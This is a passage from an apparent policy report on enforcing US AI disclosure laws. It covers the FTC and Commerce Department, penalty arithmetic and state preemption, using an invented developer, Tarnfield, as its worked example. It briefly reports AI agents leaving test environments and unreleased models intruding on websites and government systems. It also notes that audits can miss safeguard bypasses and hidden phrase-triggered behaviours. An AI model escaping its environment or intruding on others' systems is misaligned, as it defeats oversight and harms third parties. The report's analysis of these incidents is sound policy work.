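Suppose H.R. 8094 became law on 1 January 2027 and its duties began on 31 March 2028, as in the earlier calendar. That day, Tarnfield publishes a disclosure page for Lark that includes the sentence "We do not train our models on your conversations." In fact, 4 million of the 50 million documents in Lark's training data came from users' chats.

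In August a woman complains to the FTC that Lark has repeated her family's odd nickname for her medicine, which she remembers typing only into Lark. The complaint is weak evidence, since a relative could have posted the nickname online. A month later a former engineer sends the agency an internal message that lists "chat logs" among the training sources.

FTC staff would then ask for a civil investigative demand, the agency's form of subpoena for consumer-protection cases. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. The staff would want the list of training sources, the records of the programs that moved the chats into the training set, every draft of the disclosure page, and the messages of whoever approved it. Tarnfield could ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If Tarnfield refused to comply, the FTC would have to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

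Deception is easy to prove on these facts. The sentence is an express claim, so the FTC can presume that it matters to users, and the training records show that it is false. The breach of the regulations is even easier to prove, because Tarnfield left chats out of its list of sources. If Tarnfield had destroyed its records, the FTC would need technical proof from the model itself, which is much harder to get.

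For a civil penalty, the FTC Act also requires that the company actually knew its conduct was deceptive and broke the rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. Tarnfield might reply that its lawyers wrote the page without asking its engineers, but this would be a poor excuse because the company kept a written list of its sources. A better defense might be that it had removed names from the chats and cut them into fragments, and honestly believed that these were no longer "conversations". More precise FTC regulations would make this argument harder.

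Tarnfield would probably settle, as most companies do. To seek a penalty, the FTC would normally refer the case to the Department of Justice, and could sue in its own name if the Department did not take the case within 45 days. The government and Tarnfield could file a complaint and an agreed order together for a judge to approve. If they could not agree, the government would sue in federal court and have to prove all of this. The FTC could instead bring the case before its own administrative judge, but that route leads to an order to stop, not a penalty.

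The order would probably matter more to Tarnfield than the lawsuit. Tarnfield would have to correct the page, tell its users what it had done, keep records, and pay an outside assessor to check its data practices every couple of years. FTC consent orders commonly last 20 years, and a company that violates one faces further penalties. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated that order.

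### Refunds

Until 2021 the FTC regularly asked federal courts to make companies return money they had earned by deception. A lower court had ordered one payday lender to pay $1.27 billion, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had been using allows only injunctions.

The FTC can still recover money for consumers under Section 19. In an ordinary deception case, it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the company broke a trade rule, the agency can go straight to court. H.R. 8094 would let it do the same for disclosure breaches.

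It would be of little use to most of Lark's users, who have paid nothing that could be refunded. Subscribers to a paid version could ask for refunds, but Tarnfield would argue that they had received the assistant they paid for. A court could in principle award damages for the use of the chats, but one person's share of a model trained on 50 million documents would be hard to price.

### Deleting the model

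The closest precedent to the Tarnfield case is the FTC's case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. According to the FTC's 2021 complaint, Everalbum told users that its app would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also used their photos to develop face-recognition technology, and kept photos after people had deactivated their accounts. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the face data it had taken without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

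The reasoning is that a company should not keep what it built from data it got by deceiving people. If Tarnfield had to delete only the chats, it would lose almost nothing, because Lark has already been trained on them.

Deletion could cost far more than a penalty. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, repeating Lark's training, which took 5 × 10^24 operations, would take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million. Retraining a model the size of Heron, Tarnfield's internal coding model, would take 4 × 10^26 operations and cost about $560 million. The cost would be much lower if the developer had used the chats only in the last stages of training, because it could go back to an earlier saved version and repeat only the training after that point.

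Anyone can download Lark, however, and Tarnfield cannot delete copies on other people's machines. An order could make Tarnfield stop distributing the model and publish a warning, but the chats would remain in every copy already downloaded.

Companies have accepted most deletion orders in settlements, so judges have rarely had to decide how far this power goes. A large laboratory would have strong reasons to fight one. It could argue that destroying a model because a small part of its training data came from chats would punish the model's hundreds of millions of users as well as the company. The remedy also fits only some false disclosures. If Tarnfield lied about how well its weapons filter worked, there would be no wrongly obtained data, and a sensible order would require the company to correct the claim and retest the filter.

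### Counting the penalty

The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation in litigation, according to National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). The agency raised the maximum from $51,744 in January 2025. The amount normally rises with inflation every January, but eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* still listed the 2025 figure in July 2026. The likely reason is White House budget guidance, which the Federal Maritime Commission followed in deciding not to raise its own penalties for 2026 (*Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties*, 2026).

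The size of the penalty then depends on what counts as one violation. Under the FTC Act, each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule is a separate violation. If Tarnfield's sentence stayed up from 31 March to 16 October 2028, that would be 200 violations, one for each day. The government could also try to count each of Lark's 14 million monthly users as a separate violation.

For comparison, Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. Tarnfield's revenue of $300 million a year is about $822,000 a day.

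| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty | Time for Tarnfield to earn it | Time for a laboratory with $65 billion a year to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false page | 1 | $53,088 | 93 minutes | 26 seconds |
| Each day | 200 | $10.6 million | 13 days | 86 minutes |
| Each user | 14 million | $743 billion | 2,477 years | 11 years |

Neither of the penalties in the last two rows would do much to deter a large laboratory. It could leave a false statement up for a year and owe at most $19.4 million, which is less than three hours of its revenue. The per-user maximum is so large that no judge would impose it. The Act requires the court to consider the company's culpability, its past conduct, its ability to pay and the effect on its business, among other things.

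Courts have counted violations by individual consumer before. Reader's Digest sent nearly 18 million mailings containing imitation cheques, in breach of an FTC order. In a case that ended in 1981, the appeals court agreed that each mailing was a violation and upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. At that rate, Tarnfield would owe about $1.4 million for its 14 million users, roughly an eighth of the daily maximum.

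Counting the users of a web page is also less natural than counting mailed letters. Very few of Lark's users would open the disclosure page, and Tarnfield would object to paying for those who never saw it. The government would have a better argument if Tarnfield had repeated the promise on the sign-up screen.

Most penalties are negotiated, and the threat of counting violations per user helps the government in those negotiations. But the outcome would be hard to predict, both for companies deciding how carefully to check a page and for the public. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by capping penalties at a share of revenue. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would allow a fine of $1.95 billion, or 11 days' revenue, for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion.

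### The FTC's AI cases

The FTC has brought several cases over claims about AI under Section 5 alone. The table lists the FTC's allegations. Most of the companies settled without admitting them.

| Company and year of complaint | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Deletion of data and models |
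| DoNotPay, 2024 | Sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Rytr, 2024 | Sold a tool that could write detailed false product reviews | Ban on selling such a tool, until the FTC set the order aside in 2025 |
| Evolv, 2024 | Overstated how well its AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects | Ban on unsupported claims; some schools could cancel contracts |
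| IntelliVision, 2024 | Claimed without adequate evidence that its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | Ban on such claims without reliable tests |
| Workado, 2025 | Claimed 98% accuracy for a program that detects AI-written text | Ban on unsupported claims; notice to customers |

Four of these cases closely match items that a disclosure law would cover. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC said it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants it made of those images. Everalbum had made false statements about user data. Evolv had exaggerated a safety measure, the scanners that schools bought to keep out knives and guns.

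The FTC could compare Workado's accuracy claim with test results because the claim gave a percentage. Workado's program had been trained mainly on academic writing, and according to the FTC, it was right only 53% of the time when independent testers tried it on ordinary text. The agency would have had a much harder time if Workado had claimed only to use "a variety of techniques" for accuracy, the phrase OpenAI uses about data processing in its California statement.

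None of the six companies trained frontier models, and none paid a civil penalty. The largest payment was DoNotPay's $193,000. These cases show that the FTC can judge claims about AI, and that a small company pays little for a single deception. They provide almost no evidence of how the agency would fare against a laboratory that could spend more on lawyers than the agency spends on the whole investigation.

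Rytr's case is different because the FTC accused it of giving other people the means to deceive, not of misleading its own customers. Two of the five commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented from the complaint. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House then told the FTC to review its investigations and final orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation, and in December the agency set the Rytr order aside. DiResta sees this as a move away from theories that might hold AI back, while the FTC continues to pursue companies that make false claims about what their AI can do.

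A disclosure duty would fit that approach fairly well, since the FTC would punish a developer for its own statements and omissions, not for its customers' conduct. But the Rytr case shows that a later Commission can release a company from a consent order long before its 20 years are up. A regulation under H.R. 8094 would stay in force until the FTC changed it through notice and comment.

### Study orders

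Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer questions about their business for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. According to National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders*, a company may ask the FTC to limit or cancel the order. The FTC can sue a company that does not comply and seek penalties if the company continues to refuse.

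The FTC's September 2025 orders on companion chatbots were of this kind. The agency sent them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies measure and limit harm to children, how they make money from engagement, what they do with the contents of conversations, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

These questions overlap heavily with what the two transparency bills would require, and the FTC could probably get many of the answers under Section 6(b) without a new law. But a study order goes to named companies at one time, and their answers are mostly confidential. The public sees only what the FTC later chooses to report, without the companies' trade secrets. When the agency studied personalised pricing, it sent its first orders in July 2024, published staff summaries in 2025 and sent a second set of orders, to nine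 other companies, in October 2026. A frontier developer can release several models in that time. H.R. 8094 would instead require every covered developer to answer a standard set of questions in public.

Study orders may help the FTC decide what to put on that form. They can also lead to enforcement, since investigations and lawsuits typically follow the agency's reports, according to National Law Review.

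### The investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites reports that the inquiry had been running for months. A senior official told Reuters that it covered the whole industry and included METR, an evaluator that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse incidents with their agents. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Reuters called the inquiry the first official law-enforcement action in the United States over out-of-control AI agents.

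The FTC sent its first known demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long, and that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and details of privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later.

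On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its planned stock-market listing to investors that day. It warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. As of 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony.

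The choice of documents suggests the agency is looking for a deception case, since marketing materials and privacy policies contain a company's promises and incident records show what happened. If a developer had told customers that its agents could not leave a test environment, and its own logs showed them leaving, the FTC could bring a case under Section 5 as it stands. It could probably get an order, but not a civil penalty for the first offence.

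The FTC would find it harder to act on incidents in which the developer broke no promise. Many of these involved unreleased models that intruded on websites or government systems, whose owners had bought nothing from the developer and hadn't relied on its claims. The FTC would have to argue that the developer's conduct was unfair and show substantial injury to consumers. Ferguson told Reuters in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that reviews of the logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he is right, a developer would find it difficult to present an intrusion as an accident outside its control, which would help with one part of the FTC's case.

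Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up in October. After Anthropic disclosed what the task force called "fraudulent" use of government systems, it announced that every AI company must immediately report and fix such incidents. H.R. 8094 contains no similar incident duty, and Curi's account of the order mentions no statute behind it. Unless Congress has passed one, the FTC could not treat a company's failure to report as a trade-rule violation, and would again have to find a promise the company broke or an injury it caused.

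## Which regulator should enforce, and what happens to state law

H.R. 8094 and the Senate's AI Systems Transparency Act (ASTA) both rely on the FTC for enforcement. The leading House bill on frontier AI assigns enforcement to the Commerce Department instead, and California, New York and Illinois have assigned it to their attorneys general. Congress has to choose an enforcer and decide whether a federal law should preempt the state laws.

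### The case for the FTC

The FTC has jurisdiction over most businesses, whatever they sell. It could act against a laboratory that made a false claim about its model, a start-up that repeated the claim in ads for a tutoring app, and a toy maker that put the app inside a doll. A regulator created for frontier developers could probably act only against the laboratory.

The FTC also has long experience comparing a company's claims with its records. Its AI cases so far have been against small companies, but a case against a large developer would depend on the same kinds of evidence. FTC lawyers have already demanded incident records from OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress would not have to create a new office or wait for it to hire investigators.

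Under H.R. 8094, the FTC would have to consult NIST, the Commerce Department, the White House science office and outside experts when writing its rules, which would partly make up for its lack of technical knowledge. But the bill requires consultation only on the rules, so the FTC would investigate alone unless another agency agreed to help.

### Staff and mandate

The FTC's fiscal 2026 budget request, made in 2025, provided for about 1,100 full-time staff, down from about 1,300 in 2024. The current number may differ. They handle mergers and monopolies as well as scams, advertising and privacy across the economy, and most are lawyers, economists and investigators, not engineers.

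How much that matters depends on what the FTC is checking. Anyone can see that a company has not published a required page. A lawyer with the training records can show that a data summary left out users' chats. But to check a claim that a filter stops 97% of questions about weapons, the FTC would need engineers who can rerun the test.

Another objection is that the FTC exists to protect consumers, while some of the worst AI incidents, such as the Medicare breach, harm people who never bought anything from the developer. H.R. 8094 would remove most of the legal obstacle, but the FTC's consumer-protection mandate would still shape its rules. An agency used to dealing with advertisements and hidden settings may write good disclosure forms for user data but not for what a model can do inside the laboratory.

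### The President's power over the FTC

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but the only reason he gave them was that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter's lawsuit relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld that limit.

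The Court ruled against her 6–3 on 29 June 2026. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that Chief Justice John Roberts kept only one observation from the old decision, that a president's removal power need not cover an agency with no executive power. The FTC investigates and sues companies, so that exception does not apply to it.

The firings left two commissioners, both Republicans. Two days after the ruling, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on the AI accuracy statement that Trump had ordered in December. The agency is now likely to follow the President's priorities on AI, so it might go easy on a company he favours or pursue one he dislikes. In September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats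 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The FTC was investigating both companies at the time. There is no public evidence that the accord has affected the investigation, but a law meant to help the public trust what developers publish would be less likely to succeed if the public did not trust its enforcer.

Congress could not solve this problem by choosing a different federal agency. The President can already remove senior Commerce officials at will. A new independent commission would probably have the same problem, because the Supreme Court's ruling is likely to affect many of the more than two dozen multi-member agencies whose members Congress had protected from removal in the same way (CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling*).

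A more promising remedy is to add enforcers whom the President cannot fire. Congress did this in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The FTC writes and enforces the rules under that law, but state attorneys general can also sue violators in federal court. H.R. 8094 gives them no such role, but a short amendment could add one.

### The Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have twice proposed the Commerce Department as the regulator. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large developers to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, which would also have licensed private auditors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing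 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports a penalty of $1 million per violation.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the two introduced on 23 July, is stricter. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive incident reports. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in could seek up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

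The bill also replaces the draft's revenue threshold. It would define a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Tarnfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, earned too little to be covered by the June draft, but it has spent $1.1 billion on AI research in three years, so the FRONTIER Act would cover it. Tarnfield would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report any catastrophic risk from Heron, the internal coding model that H.R. 8094 would probably not cover.

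Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding of risk by the Secretary. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The FTC has no comparable emergency power, and neither of the FTC bills is known to add one.

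Anthropic's draft bill also relies on the Commerce Department but requires it to go to court to halt a model. Only a federal judge in Washington could order the halt, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts adds that the draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Depending on the wording, a developer might use that clause to fight an FTC order to delete a model trained on deceptively obtained data, even though such an order is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

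Commerce's main advantage is technical expertise. CAISI tests models, and in 2025 it published an evaluation comparing the performance and security of DeepSeek's models with those of American ones. But CAISI has no record of punishing companies, and a new under secretary would start without one. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would also be ineffective without such staff.

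The department also promotes American business, which can conflict with policing it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling restricted chips to China. According to the report, Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. A different part of Commerce handles chip exports, and one disputed case proves little about how an AI office would behave. Still, the new office would regulate companies as powerful as Nvidia.

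### State attorneys general

California's SB 53 lets only the state's attorney general sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 closely resembles both laws.

States have already brought cases over companies' claims about AI under their ordinary consumer laws. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to disclose what such figures mean and how it calculates them. States can also win large sums, as Texas did the same year when it obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over the company's use of face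 data.

State attorneys general do not depend on the President, but nearly all are elected politicians with their own priorities. In November, Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and any of the five may now make different choices about AI companies. A developer that angered one party would still face enforcers from both. The drawback is that the 50 offices could each interpret the same vague phrase differently.

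A state disclosure law can help people everywhere, because someone in Ohio can read what California requires a developer to publish. But a confidential report, such as an incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services, does not automatically reach officials in Ohio, who could be dealing with the same model.

### The EU's AI Office and national consumer authorities

Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for foundation models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and, if necessary, have them restricted or withdrawn from the market. It has used these powers for only a few months, beginning with requests for information in August.

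Ordinary consumer authorities can also act on AI claims. In June 2025 Italy's AGCM, which enforces both competition and consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, alleging that it did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent answers. The AGCM closed the case without a fine about six months later, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings. It needed no AI statute, and it got a result from a foreign company faster than the FTC could write rules under H.R. 8094. But better warnings are a simple remedy, and the AGCM did not have to decide whether DeepSeek's safety tests were sound.

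The table compares the penalties a company would face under each law for leaving one false statement about a safeguard on its website for 200 days. It assumes that the statement breaches every law in the table, and that each day counts as a separate breach only under the FTC Act and the FRONTIER Act.

| Enforcer | Main powers | Maximum penalty | Time for a laboratory with $65 billion a year to earn it |
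|---|---|---|---|
| FTC under H.R. 8094 | Demands for records; lawsuits; long-lasting orders | $10.6 million | 86 minutes |
| Commerce and the Justice Department under the FRONTIER Act | Audits; lawsuits; suspension of a model in an emergency | $200 million | 27 hours |
| California's attorney general under SB 53 | Lawsuits | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York's attorney general under the RAISE Act | Lawsuits | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | 8 or 24 minutes |
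| European Commission | Demands for documents; evaluations; restriction or withdrawal of a model | 3% of turnover, or $1.95 billion | 11 days |
| Italy's AGCM | Bans on a practice; binding commitments; fines | €10 million | About an hour and a half |

Only the EU's penalty would by itself be large enough to worry a leading laboratory. American enforcers would have to rely on long-lasting orders, bad publicity and, under the FRONTIER Act, the power to suspend a model.

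The FTC seems best placed to police what developers tell the public about user data and training data, where the evidence is ordinary business records. Commerce is better suited to judging safety tests and incidents in unreleased models. Congress could divide the work that way. Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention the FTC in its summary of the FRONTIER Act, so the FTC would presumably still handle developers' false statements to consumers. State attorneys general could enforce both sets of rules in case the federal agencies did not.

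### How preemption works

Congress can expressly preempt state law by passing a statute with a clause that bars states from regulating a subject. Without such a clause, courts set a state law aside mainly when a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal one.

H.R. 8094 has no preemption clause, and a developer could easily publish the twelve items that California's AB 2013 requires alongside whatever the FTC asked for, so both laws would probably stand. H.R. 8094 would therefore add a federal disclosure requirement to the state ones rather than create the single national rule that industry groups want. None of the published accounts of ASTA mentions state law.

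The bill doesn't expressly protect state laws either. A future FTC could assert in its regulations that its disclosure form was meant to be the only one, and companies could then try that argument in court. Congress could prevent this with one sentence preserving state laws that require more disclosure.

### What the December 2025 order asked of the FTC

The administration has tried to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting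 state laws.

The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The agency published its proposed statement on 1 July, nearly four months late, and had not finalized it by the end of November.

The main target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. If the law led a developer to adjust a model that ranks job applicants so that it stopped marking down older applicants, then under the FTC's theory the hidden adjustment would deceive users, because they expect the model's unadjusted best answer. A law like Colorado's would then be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase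 State AI* (2026)).

The FTC's own proposal weakens the theory. According to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026), a company can avoid liability by telling users truthfully and prominently what its model aims to do. The developer in the example could therefore adjust the model as Colorado required and disclose the adjustment as the FTC required, which would leave little conflict for a court to resolve. Moriarty finds that the statement barely argues for preemption, and National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* notes that it contains no formal preemption rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

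Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect disclosure laws, because a developer can publish a safety framework for California without changing any of its model's answers. No court has settled the question. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May, before judges had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The White House has also directly opposed a state transparency bill. In a February letter to the leader of Utah's Senate, it called HB 286 "unfixable". The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

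### From a three-year freeze to a floor

The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. According to Trahan's office, it would have displaced AB 2013, the California law that requires training-data summaries. The draft's main duties, as the Washington Examiner describes them, were about catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and accidents, so Californians could have lost the right to those summaries without getting a federal version. OpenAI's one-page statement suggests the immediate loss would have been small, but California would also have been unable to pass a stronger law.

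The ban's scope was unclear. The newspaper reports that the draft would have left Illinois's SB 315 alone, even though it regulates the developers of the largest models. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would use the provision to challenge state measures in court. They had good reason to worry, since "development" could cover almost anything a developer does before release.

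The FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, and its sponsors' summary mentions no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting. They could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce general consumer law. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the training data summary it requires is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

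The sponsors aim the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft closely followed those laws, so developers would still have many similar duties under federal enforcement. But the clause's word "new" fits SB 53 poorly, because that law is already in force. California could argue that the clause blocks only later laws. A developer would reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties.

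On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

A floor can be difficult to apply. If federal law allowed 15 days for an incident report and New York allowed 72 hours, New York's rule would clearly be stricter. But suppose federal law required a report within 72 hours only when someone was hurt, while a state gave developers 15 days to report any intrusion into another organisation's computers. The state's deadline would be later, but its rule would cover far more incidents. Congress would have to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or single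 provisions, and who decides until a court rules. It could copy the federal health-privacy rules, which let stricter state laws stand and define what counts as stricter.

### What companies, states and advocates want

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He argued at a panel on 1 December that companies need one consistent standard and that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him summarizing the issue as "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?"

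CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Far fewer state laws cover frontier safety than AI generally. Developers of the largest models, which are not small businesses, have three closely related state laws to follow, in California, New York and Illinois, and can use much of the same document for each.

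Some companies don't want the federal duties that would come with a single standard. NetChoice, another trade group, objected that the June draft's audits could expose trade secrets. Anthropic would accept testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and its draft would override only some state laws on those subjects.

At the same panel, Fiefia accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies much of the consistency they want, but under the strictest rules, which most of them probably don't want.

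Safety groups are divided about the trade. The Alliance for Secure AI Action supported the audits in the June draft but still thought states should lead. The Tech Oversight Project rejected the draft outright because it would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Two union leaders called the draft a giveaway to the industry. Some Republicans dislike preemption too, and Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter".

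### Where the negotiations stand

In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on a broader bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They discussed a legal duty for developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, a government power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that they disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The senators published no bill text. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

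Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and from January 2027 will hold them by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every member voted and no Democrat defected.

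Trump might well veto a strict bill. In its March legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A bill that left stronger state laws in place would give him little of the national standard he wants. Cruz still hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

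As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal law should preempt state standards or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final bill. The FTC bills are not central to these discussions. Crowell & Moring's mid-November review, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), began its section on frontier-model safety with the FRONTIER Act, which by then had 11 co-sponsors, and did not mention H.R. 8094 or ASTA there. The FTC bills' sponsors could reintroduce them next year, or try to add their rules on training data and user data to a bill that Commerce would enforce.

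## How a disclosed claim can be checked

Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot answers a particular question, but customers don't have the access needed to check where its training data came from or whether its developer monitors the agents it runs internally.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which lets a tester send a model questions and read the answers but not look inside it. The tester can try only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and may miss a disguised request that gets past a safeguard or a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but defends it because it works on any system, exposes few of the developer's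 secrets and shows how the product behaves in practice.

Little dispute remains over whether deeper access allows closer scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that it does, although companies have not yet built much of the secure testing infrastructure that is technically possible. The remaining question is how much access is needed to check each claim.

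### What each claim needs

A tester may have any of six kinds of access:

- public use, through an ordinary account with the same filters and limits as every customer;
- raised limits, with permission to send thousands of questions and a promise that the developer will not ban the account;
- versions with the safeguards off, either without filters or without the training to refuse;
- model internals, from the probability the model gives each word up to its full parameters;
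- training records, meaning the datasets and the logs of the programs that collected and filtered them;
- internal logs of the company's tests and agents, together with interviews with its staff.

The table applies these to claims that Tarnfield, the invented developer from the earlier sections, might make about its messaging assistant Lark and its internal coding model Heron.

| Claim | Test | Least access needed | What a good result leaves open |
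|---|---|---|---|
| No child under 13 can open an account without a parent's consent | Try to open one | Public use | Children who lie about their age |
| Lark refuses 99% of questions about weapons | Ask several hundred varied questions | Raised limits, no bans | Disguises the tester did not try |
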